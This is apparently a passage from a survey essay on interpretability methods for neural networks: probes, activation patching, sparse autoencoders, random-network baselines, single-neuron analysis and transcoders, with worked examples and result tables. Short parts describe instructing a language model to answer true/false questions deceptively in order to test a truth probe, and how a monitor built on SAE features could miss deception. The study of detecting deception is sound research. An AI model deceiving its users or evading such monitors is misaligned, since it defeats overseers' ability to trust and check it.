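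Removal can also be incomplete. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) checked several methods with probes that had played no part in the intervention. They studied how BERT fills the gap in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy" and not "keys". On a scale from 0 to 1, removing information about whether the subject was singular or plural scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for preserving the same information about the other noun. A method that used the same kind of classifiers to switch the subject from singular to plural, or the reverse, scored 1.00 and 0.72 on the same measures.

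Canby and colleagues suggest that removal does badly because every English noun has number, so an activation with number removed doesn't correspond to any possible sentence. Their separate probes had not been trained on such activations, which may explain part of the low score. Methods that switch a value are still improving. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for a new method of this kind on two more recent language models.

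Researchers can detect some of the damage that removal causes by applying the same removal where it should have no effect. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes 54 artificial "lesions" that disrupt language models' answers, some of them in ways meant to resemble aphasia. Removing the direction associated with a lesion could undo the lesion's effect. But removing the same direction from the undamaged model also changed its answers in all 54 cases, so the first result was not good evidence that the lesion worked through that direction.

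If removing a property has no effect, the model may still use it, because it may have another copy. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy, so the later layers had evidently recovered much of it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) cites several studies of a related effect called self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate when researchers disable earlier ones. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) examines a small model in which disabling all eight attention heads in a single layer made little difference on average to how well the model coped with corrupted inputs.

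### Counting objects in images

Activation patching, or interchange intervention, changes information without erasing it. Researchers run a model on two inputs and copy some activations from the first run into the second. If the second run's answer moves towards the first's, the copied activations affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares this test with linear probes in a vision transformer that had learned to count up to ten black squares and rectangles without error. The model has a list of activations, called a token, for each patch of the image, and it bases its answer on an extra classification token that gathers information from the others.

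In one experiment by Huang and Chang, the first image contained objects A and B, and the second contained only A. When they copied A's token from the first run into the second at the middle layers, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. Object A looked the same in both images, so its token must have contained something about the rest of the image. Yet probes could not read the count accurately from object tokens at these layers.

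One explanation is that these tokens contained a partial tally. In another experiment, the first image had a rectangle and two squares, and the second had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's token from the first image into the second raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. A probe trained to find the total could easily miss a partial tally. The linear probes might also have missed a total stored in a more complicated form, although the same type of probe could read the count from the classification token at the same depth.

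In the final layers, probes read the count from object tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens no longer changed the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that the classification token's prediction was already fixed by then, so the count in the object tokens no longer affected it.

The classification token is harder to interpret. Probes could read the count from it with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang think the middle layers were still writing information from the object tokens into it. If so, those layers may have overwritten the copied count, and the lack of an effect does not show that the model did not use the original count. The study covered one network and 20 pairs of images, so it is unclear how common these patterns are.

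### What a truth probe reads and what changes the answer

Even when a probe's direction affects a model's behaviour, the parts of that direction the probe relies on most may have less effect on the behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied this with a probe for true and false statements. They instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly, and removing its whole direction reversed 18.1% of the model's answers.

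To find out which parts of the direction were responsible, they used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rebuilds activations from a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. If feature i has direction dᵢ and activation fᵢ, the probe's reading is approximately

w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ).

They ranked the 16,384 features by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and then by how much a small change in each one affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though we would expect about two or three by chance. They then removed 16 features at a time.

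| Features removed | Answers reversed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest effect of a small change | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features closest to the probe's direction shifted the probe's output three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but they reversed only half as many answers. This supports the claim that a probe can detect information that has little influence on the network's behaviour.

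The features in the fourth row, however, had the largest effect on both the probe and the model. Tiwari and colleagues chose them based on how active each feature was as well as its direction. A feature can closely match the probe's direction but contribute little because it is seldom active. In this case, the probe did lead to features that mattered, but its weights alone were a poor guide to which ones.

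Removing the whole direction left most of the model's answers unchanged, even though the probe was nearly perfect. The model may have had other copies of the information, or its preference may often have been too strong for removing one direction to reverse. On 800 statements, removing the features that were high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%, so the removal did not make the model more honest.

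### Predicting activations from properties

Accuracies for different properties are hard to compare. In wav2vec2, a speech model, a probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but this does not mean that the speaker's identity has more influence on the activations. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, therefore reversed the direction of the probe. Their encoding probe predicts the activations from a set of properties, and they measure the share of variation it fails to explain:

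unexplained variance = (squared prediction error) / (total squared variation).

An encoding probe, which predicts a model's internal representations from properties such as speech sounds and speaker identity, can be retrained without one property to measure how much worse its predictions become. In wav2vec2, leaving out speech sounds increased the error more than leaving out speaker identity, although speakers were easier to identify from the representations. After further training to recognise speakers, the model's top layers encoded almost entirely speaker information. Ordinary probes could still identify speech sounds in those layers, but leaving the sounds out of the encoding probe hardly made its predictions worse.

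The method also helps with correlated properties. A probe that seems to detect grammar may instead be detecting particular words, since many words nearly always have the same grammatical role. In BERT, leaving out grammatical properties made the predictions worse even when the encoding probe still had information about the words, so the activations contain some grammatical information beyond which words are present. But if two properties always match, leaving out either one doesn't make the predictions worse, so both will seem to contribute nothing.

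Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is observational and cannot establish what information the model uses. For example, suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with variances of 99 and 1, and the model outputs the second. A property that determines only the second coordinate explains 1% of the activation's variance, even though it fully determines the output. The measured contributions also depend on which properties researchers include and in how much detail they describe each one.

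### The parallel debate in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about brain scans. They train classifiers to tell from a person's brain activity what the person is looking at, and many have treated success as strong evidence of what that activity represents. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. A classifier will use any pattern that separates the categories, including patterns the rest of the brain never uses. They suggest linking what a classifier decodes to behaviour, for example by checking whether it predicts how quickly people respond. Such a link is still a correlation, and neuroscientists can rarely alter the fine patterns a classifier detects to see whether behaviour changes.

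## Sparse autoencoders: features of the activations or features of the model

A probe can find only a property that researchers have thought of and labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels to turn a network's activations into a dictionary of thousands of features, many of which seem to match recognisable concepts, such as legal terms or words for kindness. Researchers looking through the dictionary may come across concepts they would never have thought to probe for. But a feature can appear in the dictionary because it is common in the texts, whether or not the model uses it.

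SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. The directions overlap, but they interfere little as long as only a few concepts are present at a time. If the hypothesis is right, a single unit helps represent many unrelated concepts, and researchers have to separate the directions before they can interpret them.

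### How an SAE finds and labels features

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the activations x at one layer into a much longer list of feature activations z, most of which are 0. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c.

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with 0. Each feature j has a direction dⱼ, and zⱼ is how strongly the feature is active. Training adjusts the directions, along with W, b and c, to minimise the average of

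‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Some newer SAEs limit the number of active features directly. TopK SAEs, for example, keep only the k most active features for each input.

At each layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, the activations for one word are a list of 2,304 numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on this model. About 160 of those features were active at a time in their main comparison.

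Nobody can label that many features by hand, so researchers use language models. Korznikov and colleagues gave a language model up to 15 of the texts that activated a feature most strongly and asked it to describe the feature briefly. A second model then used the description to guess which of 100 other texts activated the feature. Half of them did. The share of correct guesses is the feature's interpretability score.

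Neither the training objective nor this score depends on anything after the chosen layer, so, as with a probe, deleting the later layers would not change the results.

### Structure that the model ignores

In January 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that sparse autoencoders are likely to find features of the activations instead of features of the model. The first kind help describe how the activations vary, while the model's own computations depend on the second.

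Their simplest example is a model with two inputs, x and y. All the data lie on a complicated curve, but the model treats x and y as unrelated and would do the same calculation for any point off the curve. Because the activations depend on x and y, they lie on a curve too. An SAE can reconstruct them with few active features by assigning each feature to a short segment of that curve. These features would correctly describe the curve, which has no role in the model's computation. Real texts contain far more regularities than any model can learn to use, and the activations may preserve many of them.

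*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…*, a forum post on whether SAEs recover a model's own features, describes a hypothetical language model that has never seen Wikipedia. If someone trains an SAE on its activations on text that includes Wikipedia articles, the SAE will probably find a feature for Wikipedia's citation style, although the model never had a reason to learn one. This is only a thought experiment, and the model might use such a feature if it had learned a similar style from other reference works.

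A model's own calculations can also produce structure that it doesn't use. The Apollo researchers describe a layer of ten units that together approximate x². The next step takes a fixed weighted sum of the units' values, so only one direction in their ten-dimensional space affects the output. An SAE has to rebuild the activations in all ten dimensions, and nothing in its training favours the direction that affects the output. With a single function, a researcher could find that direction from the weights. It would be much harder in a layer where 40,000 units compute 80,000 such functions at once, with each unit taking part in many of them.

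### Red squares and blue circles

The Apollo researchers' best-known example is a model that represents red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Later layers read the colour and the shape separately, so the features of the model are red, blue, square and circle. An SAE with four features will learn the four combinations instead.

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for square and −1 for circle. A red square is then (1, 1). If every feature direction has length 1, an SAE can rebuild this point perfectly in two ways.

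| Dictionary | How it rebuilds a red square | Active features | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) | 2 | 2λ |
| Combinations | 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries have four features and no reconstruction error, but the combinations have a lower penalty, so training will favor them. Increasing λ makes the difference in penalty larger.

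SAEs don't always learn combinations. Suppose three features of one kind and three of another are active at the same time. Representing every pairing would take nine active features, while representing them separately would take six, so the SAE would learn the separate features. But the model might still be using the combinations, since the sparser description isn't necessarily the one that suits its later layers.

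### Replies to the argument

Several readers replied that researchers can intervene on a feature and see whether the model's answer changes. This test rules out features that have no effect. The Apollo researchers answered that it can't show whether a feature is one of the model's own or only close to one, and that it is often unclear how the model should behave after the intervention.

In the coloured-shapes example, removing the direction (0.71, 0.71) from a red square leaves (0, 0), which erases both the colour and the shape. This would probably change the model's answer both if it reads the two properties separately and if it responds to red squares as a single category. Changing only the colour could distinguish these possibilities, but only someone who already suspected that colour was a separate feature would try it.

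Another reader argued that combined features are still informative. Someone who finds a "red square" feature has learned that the model represents redness and squareness. Adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" on later layers also gives the effect of red. The Apollo researchers replied that the same defence would work for the network's original units, which represent the activations with no error. An SAE was supposed to work out how the model combines them. The reader answered that people can understand "red square" much more easily than a list of raw activations, and that knowing which concepts a model represents would already be a great achievement.

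I think both sides are right about different goals, and the goals of the field have been moving.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to safety work that could be useful within 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned behaviour.

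A monitor needs features that keep working in new situations, though it may not need the model's own features. The forum post about Wikipedia describes a hypothetical SAE trained on a model that plays the strategy games Civilization and Risk. The SAE finds a feature for strategic deception, but the model's deception comes from a broader feature for power dynamics, which happens to produce a distinctive pattern in these games. A monitor built on the SAE's feature would miss deception that came from the same broader feature but looked different.

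The Apollo researchers recommend using information about later layers to find features, for example from the weights or from several layers at once. They mention one method, the transcoder, which imitates a layer's computation, but acknowledge that it shares some of the SAE's problems. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner provide some evidence for looking at later layers. They report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

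### SAEs trained on random networks

If interpretable features were a sign of what a model has learned, a network with random weights should not have many. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used such networks as a null baseline, a comparison in which the thing to be explained is absent. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, in five versions:

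- the ordinary trained model
- the model's own starting weights, before any training
- new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings left in place
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers for every word, so that a word had a different embedding each time it occurred.

To score a feature, they marked words in a text and asked a language model whether these were the words that activated the feature, given its description. They also measured how many different words each feature responded to. If a share pₜ of a feature's activation falls on word t, its token entropy is

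H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

A feature that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits.

| Version | Interpretability in the largest model | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | well above chance | rises in later layers |
| Random weights | similar to trained | usually lower, with no similar rise |
| Random input | near chance | high throughout |

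The random networks' features were easy to describe because they tended to be simple. A word such as "kitchen" enters a random network as the same list of numbers each time, which leaves a recognisable trace in later layers. An SAE can find this trace as a feature, and the label "the word *kitchen*" will correctly predict when that feature is active. The label describes the data accurately even though the network has learned nothing about kitchens.

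A short calculation shows how random weights can preserve such structure. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly inactive features and D contains their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions change from D to WD, but the same few features are active. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions between these multiplications. In small artificial tests, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can even make their inputs sparser, but they did not determine which effect explains the results for language models.

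Earlier studies had found clearer differences. In 2023, Anthropic researchers reported that interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found that random networks scored relatively low among their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because many of its concepts correspond to rare words. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or tied to any one symbol.

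Heap and colleagues also point out that a random network still computes something, if only by preserving or amplifying the sparse structure of its input, and that an SAE might describe this correctly. Changing the "kitchen" direction in a random network would generally alter its output, but nobody could predict how from the label. To show that a trained model uses a concept, researchers therefore need to find the particular change in output that the concept implies. The results show that a high average score is not enough to establish that SAEs learn something from trained models, though Heap and colleagues do not claim that they learn nothing.

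### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. Before that, they tested whether four types of ordinary SAE could recover the known features of artificial activations. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was the sum of about 20 of them.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Another type, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variation in the activations. In a more realistic test, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost exclusively the most common ones.

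This is clear evidence that an SAE can rebuild activations well from the wrong features. The exact percentages may not carry over to language models, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions is more crowded than the 160 in 2,304 dimensions that Korznikov and colleagues allowed for Gemma. TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where partly random versions of TopK were again competitive with the fully trained one.

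For the tests on Gemma, Korznikov and colleagues made three partly random SAEs. One had feature directions fixed at random values. Another could adjust its directions, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to their random starting values, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The last had a random encoder, which largely determined in advance which inputs would activate each feature. These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12:

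| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score is how accurately the best single feature identifies a concept, such as a person's profession. Guessing would score 0.5. In the causal editing test, researchers replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A perfect edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others.

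Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the partly random SAEs match the fully trained one. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. However, the probing score comes from the SAE with fixed directions and the editing score from the one whose directions could move, so no single baseline achieved all three scores. Across all the models and layers they tested, with three training runs each, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

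Some of the baselines are also less random than they sound. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting value, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training can still align a direction with a feature far better than chance. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

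When the directions could not move at all, the editing score was 0.55. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, since it preserves every fact and changes none. In another model, an SAE that explained none of the variation scored 0.485.

The interpretability score depends on which texts activate a feature, which the encoder determines. An SAE with fixed decoder directions can therefore still learn most of what the score measures. The random encoder is a stricter comparison. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. A random encoder can still produce some features with convincing labels, because among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

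Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. They recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE also train the three baselines and report the difference in scores on each test. Readers can learn little from a score of 0.90 unless they know what a partly random SAE would have scored.

### Using SAEs to study texts

Many of these objections are much weaker when the aim is to understand a collection of texts. The forum post about Wikipedia mentions a modest view of SAEs, that they are useful for describing and manipulating activations whether or not they reveal how the model represents the world. On this view, researchers can use the model to read the texts.

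Suppose a newspaper wants to know what distinguishes the headlines that people click on. A researcher could run headlines through a language model, apply an SAE to the activations and count how often each feature is active in the popular headlines and in the others. If a feature labelled "asks a question" is active in 30% of the popular headlines and 10% of the others, the researcher has a hypothesis to check by reading new headlines. The researcher can do this even if the language model doesn't use the feature to predict the next word. Similarly, the curve that misleads someone studying the Apollo researchers' model would be a real discovery for someone studying its data.

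An SAE used in this way still needs to be tested against the texts. The label has to fit headlines that were not used to choose it, and the difference between the groups has to recur in new data. The artificial tests by Korznikov and colleagues also matter here, because an SAE that recovers only common features could miss a rare but important pattern. The token-entropy results suggest that a trained model is more useful for this than a random one, whose features would often reveal little more than a word count would. A difference in clicks would not show that asking a question causes people to click.

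### Are single neurons clearer?

SAEs became popular because the network's own units, the neurons in a transformer's MLP layers, seemed too hard to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this view was largely mistaken. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped develop the idea of superposition. In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimated that about 90% of the halves have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs.

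In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found an image network in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They took this as superposition and assumed that later neurons would recover the car from the combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses the combination. It existed in the activations, but the network did not use it as a hidden representation of a car.

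Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features. A neuron also has the advantage of being part of the model, so nobody has to show that the model contains it, as they would for an SAE feature. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream.

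A neuron's label can still be misleading if it comes only from the texts that activate the neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, and an automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. The connection is obvious only from what the neuron adds to the output.

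Shone and Dunlap studied neurons' contributions and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. These interventions are better evidence about use than an interpretability score. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so switching off one neuron may have no visible effect even if the model uses it.

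In *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods can. Neurons were generally worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but better than keyword searches.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested whether descriptions of neurons could replace their actual activity. The researchers switched off a neuron in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and replaced its strong activations with values another model predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. Unlike an ordinary interpretability score, the test gives more weight to errors that affect the model's predictions. It still shows mainly that the description predicts when the neuron is active, so the researchers also traced which later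 neurons used its output.

Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated this kind of test on 23 models, allowing the same increase in error. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each word fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, although the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even the lowest share was well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues reported.

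testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what models will do in unfamiliar situations, so the choice of prompts matters. A neuron that has one clear role in the texts researchers study might have another elsewhere.

Other researchers doubt that the findings amount to a general understanding of models. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His estimate could be right even if most neurons have a clear main job, because knowing what thousands of neurons do individually does not explain how they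 produce an answer together.

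## Surrogate models and transcoders: matching outputs by a different mechanism

A surrogate model is a readable replacement for a network, or for one of its layers, that gives the same outputs. Researchers can build one instead of labelling the network's parts.

One kind of surrogate is a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Another comes from rule extraction, which dates back at least to the 1990s. It sorts a network's activations into a few groups and records how each new symbol moves the network between them. A third kind, the local linear model, imitates the network only near one input. For example, the line 2x − 1 approximates x² well near x = 1. At x = 1.1 it gives 1.2, close to the true value of 1.21, but at x = 3 it gives 5 instead of 9.

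Researchers usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity, or how often it agrees with the network, which depends on the inputs they test. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP layers of the image generator FLUX.1 schnell with more readable substitutes and compared the two versions on the same 512 prompts. The images were qualitatively the same. This is good evidence that the versions would match on similar prompts, but weaker evidence that they would match on other prompts or that they produce images through the same steps.

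### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on surrogates in areas such as criminal justice and medicine. Rudin reasons that if a surrogate always agreed with the original, nobody would need the original, so any surrogate worth having must sometimes be wrong. A surrogate that agrees 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and people who can't tell when it is wrong can't trust it at all.

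More seriously, a surrogate may reach the same answers from different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race contributed to the fit, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

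A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program gives a score of 0 to people with no previous convictions and 2 to everyone else. In the data, members of group A have either no convictions or two, and members of group B all have one. The formula

score = number of convictions + 1 if the person is in group B

matches every score in the data, and no other linear formula in these two variables does. Its fidelity is 100%, yet the program never reads a person's group. A member of group A with one conviction would reveal the difference, because the program would give a score of 2 and the formula would give 1.

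Rudin suggests calling surrogate models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and recommends making important decisions with readable models in the first place. Three rules based only on age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors.

A surrogate can still be useful where someone has checked its agreement. Suppose it always agrees with a bank's network about applicants with long credit histories, who make up 80% of the total, and agrees half the time about the rest. Its overall fidelity is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%, but the bank could reasonably use it to predict the network's decisions about the first group. Even perfect fidelity wouldn't justify treating the surrogate as a description of the network's reasoning, since models A and D always agree but calculate their answers differently.

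### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Prediction also becomes risky when the inputs change. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers trained on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The networks had to predict closing brackets, each of which must match the most recent bracket still open. The first layer seemed to compute how deeply nested each position was, and the second seemed to find the most recent open bracket at the right depth.

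The researchers simplified the second layer by taking the vectors that determine its attention and keeping only the directions in which they varied most. With four dimensions, the simplified network matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Someone who had studied only the simplified version would have expected the original to do worse on new patterns than it did.

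Another simplification made the second layer attend only to the highest-scoring position instead of spreading its attention over several. The simplified model closely matched the original on every test except strings nested more deeply than those in training. On those strings it erred in the opposite direction, scoring slightly above the original's accuracy of about 75%.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. They compressed one attention head at a time. The worst case was a head that appeared to help copy words from earlier in the code. The original and compressed versions agreed on 75% of predictions about repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in other programming languages. Deeper nesting in Java caused no noticeable gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

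A likely cause is that these methods keep whatever varies most, which may not be the information most important to the network's computation. The compressed bracket networks still distinguished odd from even depths but lost finer differences. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this problem in a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions of greatest variation, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

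### A transcoder that memorised an input

A transcoder applies the surrogate strategy to a single layer. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the activations it receives. Lindsey and colleagues used a version that writes to several layers when they traced how Claude adds.

Olah (2025) warns in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that a transcoder can produce the right output through a different computation. Replacing one layer at a time limits how different the computation can be. Similarly, two sorting programs that must have the same contents in memory after every step are probably the same program. But Olah's toy model shows that a transcoder can use a different mechanism even when it replaces only a single layer.

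The layer in the toy model computes absolute values, with two units for each input:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

In the layer, one unit handles positive values and the other handles negative ones. On data where each input is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1, a transcoder learned almost exactly the same units.

Olah then repeated one input many times in the transcoder's training data:

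p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …].

The layer itself did not change and had no special unit for p. But when p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a feature that recognised p and reproduced it, by adding this to the output:

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b).

For example, with λ = 1 and b = 2, the input p gives p·x = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The feature's value is 3 − 2 = 1, so it outputs p, the right answer. Most other inputs leave the feature at 0. The transcoder's features for x₁, x₂ and x₃ also shifted so that p no longer activated them, since otherwise the transcoder would have added p to the output twice.

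The sparsity penalty favours this arrangement. The layer's own method needs three active features for p, but the memorised feature can produce the same output alone. If p makes up 5% of the data, memorising it reduces the average number of active features per input by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of how often p was repeated and how strong the sparsity penalty was.

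The average error hides the change because the answer for p is still correct. To see the difference, leave negative inputs aside and suppose that the shifted feature for x₁ is ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), with matching features for x₂ and x₃. The first three outputs are then:

| Input | True layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
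| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |

If most of the numbers in a typical input are 0, inputs other than p rarely combine several large numbers, so the errors in the last two rows add little to the average.

### Matching the Jacobian

Olah's proposed remedy uses the layer's Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Near p, a small change in x₁ affects only y₁ in the true layer, but it affects the first three outputs equally in the transcoder above. For these three inputs and outputs, the true layer's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while all nine entries of the transcoder's Jacobian are 1.

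Jacobian matching adds a penalty to the transcoder's training:

‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries. In this example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Full Jacobians would be extremely expensive to compare in a large layer, so Olah multiplies both by a random vector and compares the results. Suppose each entry of the vector is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A quarter of the time, all three entries have the same sign and the squared difference is 12. Otherwise it is 4, and the average is again 6.

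Comparing Jacobians also avoids a problem with comparing weights. Reordering a layer's units, or doubling a unit's input weights and halving its output weights, changes the weights but not what the layer computes, so the Jacobian stays the same.

In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised feature, although the features for x₁, x₂ and x₃ remained slightly shifted. Olah notes that a transcoder could get around the penalty by developing features with large weights and very negative biases. These features would activate so weakly that they would add little to an ordinary sparsity penalty, but they would strongly affect the Jacobian. A sparsity penalty closer to a count of active features discourages this.

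A perfect match may not be desirable either, because real layers probably store many features in superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things, activating the feature should give the Jacobian one strong direction for it and nine weak ones that are side effects of sharing neurons. There is no reason for a transcoder to reproduce the weak ones.

Olah calls the note "very preliminary" and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence. A more basic limit is that Jacobian matching can't distinguish model A from model D, because the Jacobian depends only on how a layer's outputs respond to its inputs.

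### How well real transcoders match

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared Jacobians in real language models by cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder scored only about 0.3. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely matched single neurons in the original layer. Those features alone scored about 0.3, while the remaining features scored about 0.05.

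The remaining features were also less stable. Two training runs of a transcoder with about a million features, started from different random weights, had only about 22,000 features in common, and nearly half of these matched neurons. A feature that depends on the random starting weights is a poor candidate for a real part of the layer.

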